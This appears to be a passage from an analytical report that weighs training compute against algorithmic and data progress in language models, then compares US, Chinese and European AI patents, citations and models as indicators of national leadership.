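Some developers clearly get more from their compute than others, but the estimates are least certain for the companies that matter most to this question. OpenAI's estimate has a standard error of 0.69, and its 95 percent interval runs from about a fifth of the efficiency of small developers to about 550 times it. The effects for xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression is therefore evidence that some developers have proprietary techniques, but it doesn't show how much of this advantage the leading closed developers have.

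Models from the same company differ a lot too. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times more compute. Some of this difference comes from fine-tuning and specialisation, and some could come from errors in the compute figures.

Mertens and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explains 32 percent of the variation across all the models and 45 percent among the major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects explain 14 to 34 percent, shared progress 3 to 10 percent, and model effects the remaining 32 to 47 percent. Shared progress may look small because the models all came out within two and a half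 years, while their compute varied enormously.

### The best models and the most efficient ones

The frontier result comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A second comparison follows the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15 percent, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table gives each factor's contribution to the change in log-odds.

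| Contribution | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The top score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. On these estimates, the growth in compute alone would have raised the score by more than that. The model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, and Llama 2 70B did better than it predicts for a Meta model of its size.

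For the small models, the compute needed to pass 15 percent fell 50-fold, with shared and proprietary techniques contributing about equally. If small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These figures depend on the threshold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which examined earlier work on image recognition, explains that early models might have needed enormous compute to reach harder thresholds. Choosing a harder threshold therefore makes better algorithms appear to account for nearly all the gain.

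Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounted for 77 percent of the top model's score in the first period and 88 percent in the last. These shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published figures match a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP would give about 62 and 84 percent with the same regression. The changes in the table don't depend on the starting point.

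### How reliable is the share for compute?

The frontier comparison relies on an estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai, the only source Mertens and colleagues know of for large closed models, and they acknowledge that its figures are very uncertain. The GPT-4.5 figure is about eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a model released several months later. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, below the total improvement of 2.5. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 appears so inefficient.

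Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2 percent. Compared with Llama 2 70B, this is an improvement of 1.8 in log-odds, of which compute contributes 1.5. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, which fits neither the two scores nor the sum of its own components.)

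However, this check uses about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek V3, which is probably far too high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later version of the same model. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Applying the six-operations rule to all 671 billion parameters, instead of the 37 billion that are active, gives roughly the higher figure. With the lower figure, compute would contribute only about 0.5 of the 1.8, and better technique would explain most of DeepSeek's improvement on Llama 2. DeepSeek would also be more efficient than its factor of 2.3 suggests.

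Compute may also have a smaller effect on large models. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers in half by training compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds in the high-compute half and 1.10 in the low-compute half. Under the estimates for large models, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 difference in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta would be equivalent to about 31 times the compute instead of about twice. Neither set of estimates is very reliable. The high-compute half contains only 61 models, and errors in the compute figures tend to make the effect of compute look smaller than it is.

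Other checks left the results largely unchanged. Mertens and colleagues tried different transformations of the score, quarterly periods and a smooth time trend. They also repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. There, the share for compute went from 75 to 73 percent, and shared progress was worth 11 times the compute. These checks test the choice of equation and benchmark, but they can't correct errors in the compute figures.

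Compute probably contributed more than anything else to GPT-4.5, even if OpenAI used only a tenth of the estimated amount. For DeepSeek V3, technique seems to have mattered more. The data don't support a general figure as precise as 80 to 90 percent.

### Technique that the regression can misplace

The developer effect that Mertens and colleagues measure includes good datasets, engineering skill and "teacher models" as well as secrets. A company that distils another model therefore appears more efficient, because the data leave out the teacher's training compute. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. It also cites Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models, as an example of what synthetic data (training text written by other models) can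 achieve. Some of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may therefore come from compute that other developers used to train their models.

The developer effect can also leave out some proprietary technique. The regression gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period. If a company discovered a method in 2024 that tripled its efficiency, only part of the gain would raise its developer effect, and the rest would go into the model effects of its later models. If rivals learned the method within months, it would count as shared progress, even though it was secret at first. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let the developer effects change over time, and they acknowledge that the model effects include such changes.

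A more basic problem is that using more compute may itself require secret techniques. A company with a hundred times as many chips can't simply run an old recipe on all of them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that much research on models has gone into making larger runs possible. As runs grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can become too slow. A company that solves these problems first can use more compute than its rivals, and the regression attributes the resulting gain to compute. This know-how may be hard to copy, but it would hardly show up in a comparison of performance at equal compute.

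The data also leave out most of what has changed since early 2025. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the compute figures don't cover the extra computing such models do when they answer. When the researchers included these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Ho estimates that the first reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the pre-training compute. He also observes that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, technique could account for a much larger share of progress at today's frontier than in the 2022 to 2025 sample.

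Any forecast of who will catch up depends on whether such techniques spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with small budgets as eventually approaching the frontier, assuming that everyone benefits from better algorithms. Proprietary techniques could slow this considerably, as the paper notes. The long-run result would still hold as long as shared progress didn't stop completely, but it is little help in predicting who will lead in the next two years.

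### How fast algorithmic progress is

A secret's value also depends on how quickly everyone else improves, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) gives the best-known figure, about threefold a year. It used more than 200 evaluations of how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. The 90 percent interval ran from about 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The study covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

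*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of the falling price of running open models found about threefold. The agreement is weak evidence, because one figure is a guess and the other measures the cost of using models rather than training them.

Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate from the capability scores behind the ECI. They assumed that

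C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, since the models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

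Because k is in the exponent, small errors have large effects. The three families had values of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20, which gave central estimates of 20-fold, fivefold and fourfold. Together, the intervals ranged from 1 to 50. The researchers couldn't explain why the newest family was so different. The central estimate was ninefold for models with the best algorithms for their compute, rather than those with the highest capability.

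The MIRI post instead measured what it calls catch-up progress. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, its author found the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold, which MIRI rounded to 60 when it published the result in December 2025.

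Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can distil existing models and already know that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but the MIRI post deliberately kept them. The post criticises the sixfold estimate for relying on only 12 Llama models, but its own results are also unstable, with rates for individual thresholds ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. That reduction can't have been invented in a week. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average rate from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and left the median at 16-fold.

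A critic in the comments also argued that newer models are more closely tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute by using more when they answer. Still, the author and the critic made similar predictions. The author predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 20-fold in the year after its release, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

In his review, Ho's best guess is that compute efficiency across all of training improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, a company that gets three times as much from its compute as its rivals is less than six months ahead. At the 57-fold catch-up rate, the same lead is about three months.

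### Selection and scale

All these estimates use existing models rather than experiments, and developers don't choose their compute at random. In *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Parker Whitfill shows that estimates are too low if developers with better algorithms also use more compute than others in the same year, because some of the algorithms' benefit is attributed to compute. The estimates are too high if those developers use less compute. Ho accepts that, because of this bias, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated.

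The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression remove part of this bias, because they allow for one company being consistently better than another. They don't help if each company saves its newest techniques for its largest models. In that case β is too high, and the regression attributes gains from technique to compute.

A deeper difficulty is that an algorithm may be worth more at one scale than at another. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual improvements removed. Most improvements each raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements raised it by a factor of 7.9, far below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

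A few changes grew more valuable with scale. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and obtained:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
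|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

This averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both were published in research papers. On this evidence, the largest known gains were not secret, though companies with more compute benefited more from them.

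But an experiment like this can test only techniques that the researchers know about. The 2024 study implies a total gain of 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better data, smaller published improvements or secret techniques could account for it, as could errors in either estimate. The largest transformer in the experiment also had only 29 million parameters, and Ho notes in a review that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the advantage of transformers grows more slowly at large scale, the 352-fold estimate is too high.

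Scale dependence makes it hard to separate compute from technique at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two simple models. In the usual one, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so one can find A by dividing C by T. In the alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

and better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, but doubling T raises capability to 400. An analyst who assumed the usual model would credit half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, to better algorithms, although nobody had invented anything in the meantime.

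The rate of progress even depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models would improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but would not improve relative to ordinary transformers, because their advantage over transformers stays at a factor of two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may also have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth slowed, they might look for other kinds of algorithms, and the past pattern would be a poor guide to what secret research could achieve.

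Some studies don't find that scale matters this much. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* treated changes in how performance scales with compute as negligible because its statistical fits gave them little weight. Mertens and colleagues tested whether β had changed between periods and estimated a rise from 0.64 to 0.80, which would fit scale dependence. The increase was smaller than its standard error of 0.19, so it isn't clear evidence of a change, but the test could easily have missed a real one.

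### Data as a source of advantage

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that it is therefore misleading to use that name for all gains not explained by added compute. Patel and Han tested the idea by combining a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would, and the newest recipe as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

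Used together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give a much larger figure, 44-fold. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Patel and Han warn that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text.

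Companies disclose little about their data, so they could plausibly keep secrets about it for a long time. But Patel and Han obtained their 12-fold gain entirely from public data, so the importance of data doesn't show that most of the gain is proprietary.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Accurate compute figures for closed models would help most. They would need to include the compute used for reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data and training any teacher model. Developers could disclose these totals, like scores and dates, without revealing a technique. Rerunning Mertens and colleagues' regression with the correct figures would show whether GPT-4.5 was really so inefficient and whether OpenAI's factor is closer to 1 or 100.

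A direct test would be to train models with a company's private recipe and with the best published one, using equal amounts of compute, at several scales. A constant twofold advantage would equal less than eight months of shared progress, even if that progress were only threefold a year. An advantage that grew with scale would matter more, because it would be largest in the runs that outsiders can't afford to repeat. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would also need to be extended to larger models, and Ho wants better estimates for the training that follows pre-training. Patel and Han suggest comparing what companies spend on data with what they spend on compute and researchers, which would indicate how much they value each.

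Published techniques offer another test. After DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning models, other developers could use the method. If their efficiency rose soon afterwards while DeepSeek's stayed the same, the method had given DeepSeek an advantage that publication ended. If the gap remained, the advantage probably came from something a paper doesn't transfer, such as data or experience with large training runs.

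## What the indicators say about direction and national leadership

If leading developers keep their best techniques secret, patents may also give a misleading picture of which country is ahead. The United States and China are the obvious test, because China has far more AI patents while American companies have usually had the best models. Most of the figures below come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents and Europe's position, adds counts by the owner's country. CIW's newsletter article *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the scores of the two countries' best models.

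| Indicator | Period | United States | China | Leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents granted worldwide | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | China | Stanford HAI |
| AI patents, by granting office | 2023 | 48,197 | 183,302 | China | Fang and colleagues |
| AI patents, by granting office | 2010–2023 | 659,504 | 651,629 | US, narrowly | Fang and colleagues |
| AI patents, by owner's country | 2010–2023 | 80,371 | 220,463 | China | *Owning the Intelligence* |
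| Yearly growth in generative-AI families | 2023–2025 | 92% | 64% | US | WIPO |
| Share of citations to AI patents | 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% | US | Stanford HAI |
| Specialisation in AI (world average = 1) | 2010–2023 | 5.15 | 0.47 | US | *Owning the Intelligence* |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 | US | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models | 2025 | 50 or 59 | 30 or 35 | US | Stanford HAI |
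| Best model's Arena score | March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | US | CIW |
| Best open-weight model on the ECI | April 2026 | – | Kimi K2.6 | China | Epoch AI |

South Korea has the most AI patents per person, with 14.3 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States.

### Why patent counts disagree

A patent office grants patents to foreign companies as well as domestic ones. Samsung, Canon and Sony are among the largest owners of US patents in some areas of AI, so a count by office includes Korean and Japanese inventions in the US total. This helps explain why the United States and China are almost level in Fang and colleagues' totals for 2010 to 2023, while China is far ahead in *Owning the Intelligence*. The studies also define AI differently. Fang and colleagues' US total is about eight times the one in *Owning the Intelligence*, far more than foreign owners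 alone could explain.

China's lead in AI patents is about the same size as its lead in patents overall. In 2023 its office granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the US office and 3.9 times as many patents of all kinds. AI made up about a fifth of the total in both countries. The ratio for applications is similar. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports WIPO's figures of 1.9 million applications from China in 2025 and 489,766 from the United States. China's share of AI patents therefore mostly reflects how much China patents in general, rather than a special strength in AI. But AI's share of Chinese grants has risen sharply from 3 percent in 2014, when the US share was already 15 percent.

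The specialisation index in the table compares AI's share of a country's patents with its share worldwide:

specialisation = (country's AI patents / country's patents) ÷ (world's AI patents / world's patents)

China's low score of 0.47 depends on a total of 14.7 million Chinese patents. Fang and colleagues found 5.4 million for the same years because they counted only invention patents. The larger figure probably includes utility models and designs, which China grants after much less examination. With the smaller total, AI's share of Chinese patents would rise from 1.5 percent to about 4 percent, still less than half the US share in the same study.

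### What citations add

China has more AI patents than the US, but US patents have more citations. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that US AI patents received 1.15 million citations, or about 14 each, while Chinese patents received 651,000, or about three each.

Chinese patents are newer on average, so they have had less time to collect citations. Stanford HAI allowed for this with survival analysis, which estimates the time to a patent's first citation even when many patents have none yet. An estimated 19 percent of US AI patents would have no citations after ten years, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones, so age can't explain the whole gap. But if the patents granted in 2024 follow this pattern, about 55,000 Chinese patents and 13,000 US patents will eventually be cited. China would still have about four times as many cited patents, so the US lead in total citations must come from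 more citations per cited patent.

Patents also tend to cite others from their own country. About 91 percent of the citations to Chinese AI patents come from China, and 66 percent of those to US patents come from the United States. Citations from third countries give a fairer comparison. Patents from Japan, the European Union and South Korea cite US AI patents 144,751 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times, a 23-fold difference per patent. Language probably explains some of this gap, since *Owning the Intelligence* finds that countries sharing an official language cite each other about 55 percent more in its fullest models. That effect is much too small to explain the gap by itself.

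The AI Index seems to have the direction of influence between the US and China backwards. It says that US filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite US patents far less, and CIW repeats the claim. *Owning the Intelligence*, which builds on the AI Index's own patent data, reports 137,950 citations of US patents by Chinese patents and only 26,331 citations of Chinese patents by US patents.

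Fang and colleagues also find that Chinese inventors rely more on US work than the reverse. For Chinese patents, their measure is

p = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

One indicator compares how often Chinese patents cite US patents with how often they cite Chinese ones, after adjusting for how many of each exist. A value of 1 means the rates are equal. An equivalent indicator covers US patents. Both values have risen since about 2005, so the two countries' technologies have become more connected despite political tensions. Chinese AI patents draw on US patents more than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents draw on Chinese patents less than other US patents do.

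Applying the formula to the totals in *Owning the Intelligence* gives about 0.64 for China and 0.01 for the United States. These values are rough because many of the Chinese patents were too new to have citations, but the imbalance is very large.

### Comparing the countries' models

The AI Index has two counts of notable models for 2025. The chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, using a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter gives 59 and 35, with no explanation of the difference. The web page probably uses a later copy, since Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. In both counts, the United States has about 1.7 times as many models as China.

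Comparing different editions of the index can create a false trend. A summary from Fudan University gives 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The Next Web (2026) compared these figures with the new ones, 50 and 30, and reported that China's output had doubled in a year while America's had grown more modestly. But the 2026 chapter reports that the number of notable models fell in every major region. That is possible only if Epoch AI had since raised its 2024 counts above 50 and 30.

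Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. The index credits a model to every country where at least one of its authors works. The count therefore measures how many notable models a country helped to produce, and a country could lead the count without having the best model.

For the best models, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports an American lead of just 2.7 percent in March 2026 and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between them matters:

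chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. The 2.7 percent figure cannot be interpreted this way, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change it to 1.6 percent even if all the votes stayed the same.

Models that are close in votes can also be further apart in test scores. In late April 2026, the best closed model, an American one, led the best open model, a Chinese one, by several months of progress on the ECI.

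Chinese developers lead in open weights. Kimi K2.6 was the best open model on the ECI in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 led on the Intelligence Index in June. This lead depends partly on what American companies choose to release; Meta, for example, kept Muse Spark closed. The United States leads by another measure of openness: its open-source AI projects attract the most attention on GitHub, the main code-sharing website.

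### Subsidies or real capacity?

Critics argue that much of China's patent volume results from state incentives. Subsidies and official targets reward companies and universities for obtaining patents, whether or not the inventions are useful. *Китай вырвался вперед в гонке ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on figures from China's patent office, shows that such incentives continue, with more than 19,000 companies receiving preferential financing under programmes linked to patents and trademarks in the first half of 2026. The large share of uncited patents fits this explanation. The habit of filing mainly at home fits it too, since a reward for a domestic patent gives a company no reason to pay for a foreign one.

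The two countries' patents also belong to different kinds of owners. Large technology companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google dominate in the United States, while in China universities and state-owned companies file alongside Tencent and Baidu. *Owning the Intelligence* lists six universities among the world's 20 largest owners of AI patents, all of them Chinese. A university loses no sales when a rival reads its patents, so it has less reason than a company to keep inventions secret. This difference alone could give China more patents even if the two countries invented the same amount.

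Fang and colleagues defend the quality of patents from the Chinese state sector. They find that about 53 percent of private Chinese companies' citations go to state-owned companies and research institutions, and the rest to other private companies. Private companies would presumably ignore the state sector's patents if they were worthless. But the comparison is persuasive only if it adjusts for how many patents each group owns. If the state sector held 53 percent of the patents, citing at random would produce the same result. Fang and colleagues also cite the higher stock-market value of AI patents, but that evidence covers only listed companies and has the problems discussed earlier.

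The two countries patent in similar areas. *Owning the Intelligence* measures the overlap as

overlap = Σ min(aₖ, bₖ)

where aₖ and bₖ are the shares of each country's AI patents in technology class k. Two countries that each put half their patents into vision and half into speech would score 1, and two with no class in common would score 0. The United States and China score 0.78. Fang and colleagues also find similar subfields, with planning and control the largest in both countries, followed by vision and hardware. This is a little easier to reconcile with real research than with companies filing whatever earns a subsidy, although copying American research would also produce a high overlap.

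The best evidence of Chinese capacity in AI comes from outside the patent system. Chinese developers produced at least 30 notable models in 2025, and the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. These figures show real strength, but China's 74 percent share of patents greatly exaggerates it, because no measure of models or influential research shows a sixfold lead over the United States.

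### DeepSeek and the companies that don't patent

The mismatch is clearest in comparisons of individual companies. The patent figures here are from WIPO and National Law Review's *WIPO Data Shows China's Generative AI Patent Surge Outpacing the World* (2026), and the model counts are from the AI Index.

| Organisation | Generative-AI patent families, 2014–2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
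| Tencent | 2,702 | Not among the 20 organisations listed |
| Ping An Insurance | 2,240 | Not listed |
| Baidu | 1,902 | 1 |
| State Grid Corporation of China | 1,144 | Not listed |
| Alphabet | 1,083 | 12 |
| Nvidia | 497 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 (all patent filings) | 19 |
| DeepSeek | One known joint application | 4 |

A company's patent count is a very weak indicator of whether it can build a frontier model. A ranking by patents would put State Grid, an electricity company, ahead of Google, and would leave out DeepSeek, whose R1 came within 0.4 percent of the best American model's Arena score in February 2025. Patenting and model-building can still go together, as they do at Alphabet.

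Patent counts therefore overstate China's position by including a very large number of filings from universities, insurers and utilities, and understate it by missing some of the country's best model developers. If these errors happened to cancel out, the total might look about right, but it could become inaccurate as soon as either changed.

### Europe's position

*Owning the Intelligence* counts 16,689 AI patents for the European Union between 2010 and 2023, fewer than half as many as Japan or South Korea. The EU has more organisations with AI patents than Japan does, but they average about six patents each. Philips, the EU company with the most, ranks 60th in the world.

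European patents do better on citations. They receive about as many in total as South Korean patents, although there are less than half as many of them, and later patents cite them sooner than they cite Japanese ones. But European inventors depend heavily on American work. EU patents cite US AI patents 55,021 times and other EU ones 19,498 times.

The study also tests whether EU membership helps AI knowledge spread between member countries. It uses a gravity model, which economists developed to explain trade. The model predicts more citations between countries that are close together or have many AI patents. A 1 percent increase in either country's AI patents goes with roughly 0.7 percent more citations between them. After accounting for factors like these, the study finds no significant effect of EU membership. It concludes that Europe is not an independent centre of AI invention on the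 scale of the United States or China. That conclusion covers only patented work, so it could miss a European developer that relies on secrecy or publication.

### What generative-AI patents cover

Images and video are the largest category of generative-AI patents, with more than 13,800 families in 2025, according to InfoCom's *Πάνω από 56.000 νέες πατέντες GenAI μέσα σε δύο χρόνια* (2026). Other categories have grown at very different rates:

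| Type of content | Families in 2023 | Families in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About 3,400 | Nearly 11,800 | 3.5-fold |
| 3D models | 908 | 2,484 | 2.7-fold |
| Software code | 339 | 1,616 | 4.8-fold |
| Molecules, genes and proteins | 523 | 766 | 1.5-fold |

Code is the fastest-growing category but accounts for only about 4 percent of generative-AI patent families, although programming has become one of the main uses of frontier models. Patents on speech and music fell in 2024, while companies were releasing many new voice products. WIPO suggests that these products increasingly use general language models, so their patents may now appear under text. A category can therefore shrink because the technology has changed, even if interest in the application is growing.

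Patents on agents have also increased quickly. Axios, using IFI CLAIMS data, reports that they made up 15 percent of AI patents worldwide in the latest analysis, up from 7 percent in the previous one. US applications rose 40 percent in 2025 and 62 percent over two years, which implies growth of about 16 percent in the first year. Nvidia filed the most in the United States, followed by Microsoft and Google.

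National trends in language patents were a misleading guide to US interest in the technology. US grants in natural language processing peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then fell, while Chinese grants rose sharply. Shortly afterwards, American companies released the models that transformed the field.

### Did patents signal the major changes in advance?

A patent's filing date is evidence of when an inventor was working on something, but the public gets any warning only after the usual publication delay:

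warning time = release date − (filing date + 18 months)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To give any warning, an application would normally have needed a filing date before June 2021.

Patent counts were late to show the rise of large language models. WIPO assigned 881 of the patent families published in 2023 to large language models and 2,370 to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method used mostly to make images. Most of these applications dated from mid-2021 to mid-2022, at least a year after OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper. By 2025 the counts were more than 14,100 for language models and 5,245 for GANs, but most of the 2025 families came from applications filed after ChatGPT's release.

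Changes in vocabulary don't explain the delay. Adding the 126 families that WIPO labelled "autoregressive" in 2023 would bring the language-model total to about 1,000, still less than half the GAN total. Citation patterns may have contained an earlier signal, but Rezazadegan and colleagues' ranking, which put text generation first, came out only in 2024.

WIPO's counts can't be used to answer the question for reasoning models, because none of the five model types it sorts patents into is for reasoning. Patent applications are also normally published 18 months after filing, so one filed the day OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 would have become public in March 2026. By then, DeepSeek-R1 had been available to download for almost 14 months, along with DeepSeek's account of how it trained the model. In January 2022, Google researchers had already published a paper on chain-of-thought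 prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning in steps.

Patents on agents are the best evidence that patents can be an early signal. If IFI CLAIMS's figures for 2025 mostly reflect applications filed in 2023 and 2024, many inventors were working on agents before OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. But most of these applications became public only around the time the products appeared, or later. The word "agent" is also much older than language models, so part of the increase could come from applicants using a fashionable term for ordinary automation.

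| Change | Early research paper | Closed release | Open-weight release | Patent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | GPT-2, 2019 | Behind GANs in 2023, ahead by 2025 |
| Reasoning models | Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | No separate WIPO category |
| Agents | ReAct, October 2022 | Operator, January 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | From 7% to 15% of AI patents in IFI CLAIMS's latest analysis |

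The ReAct method lets a language model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searching for information. The open-weight column lists prominent examples, not necessarily the first model of each kind. It includes Kimi K2.6 because that model overtook Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model, on agent tasks.

In all three cases the paper came out before the closed release, but important papers are much easier to identify afterwards. Paper counts are also slow to reflect changes in the field. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT, the AI Index found 118,490 papers on computer vision and 52,990 on natural language processing. A researcher who followed only these totals would have seen vision as the centre of the field. Open-weight releases usually come later than papers, but they let outsiders check that a method works.

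### Where patents are a good guide

Patents are most useful for seeing which industries are trying to apply AI. Denmark's AI patents overlap less with those of the United States and China than any other country's in the AI Index do, because many concern wind power and energy. Car makers account for about 5 percent of the manufacturers with AI patents but 16 percent of those manufacturers' AI patents, which reflects the industry's investment in self-driving technology. State Grid, a large utility, isn't a leading model developer, but its filings show that it wants to use generative AI. However, the industry codes in *Owning the Intelligence* describe only a patent's owner, so they don't show whether a manufacturer plans to use an invention in its own factories or sell it to others.

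Hardware should also be easier to follow, because competitors can buy a chip and examine it. Nvidia published 333 of its 497 generative-AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, evidence of its expansion from chips into software and models. Manufacturing is harder to follow. *Owning the Intelligence* counts only 6,586 AI patents for Taiwan, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Its advantage lies largely in production methods, which a company can keep secret and a search for AI patents would mostly miss.

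For large established companies, patents are a long record of changing priorities. Baidu and Tencent overtook IBM in yearly AI patents in 2023, after IBM had led for many years. IBM has 821 generative-AI patent families, but only 220 are from 2024 or 2025, compared with 640 of Alphabet's 1,083. These figures are good evidence of where each company is seeking protection, though IBM's lower rate could mean less invention or more secrecy.

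Patents are least useful for tracking changes in training methods. WIPO's five categories describe types of model, so they can't show whether developers are moving from larger training runs to better data or more reinforcement learning. Chinese developers have published some of their training methods alongside open models, so their technical reports are likely to reveal more than a patent search.
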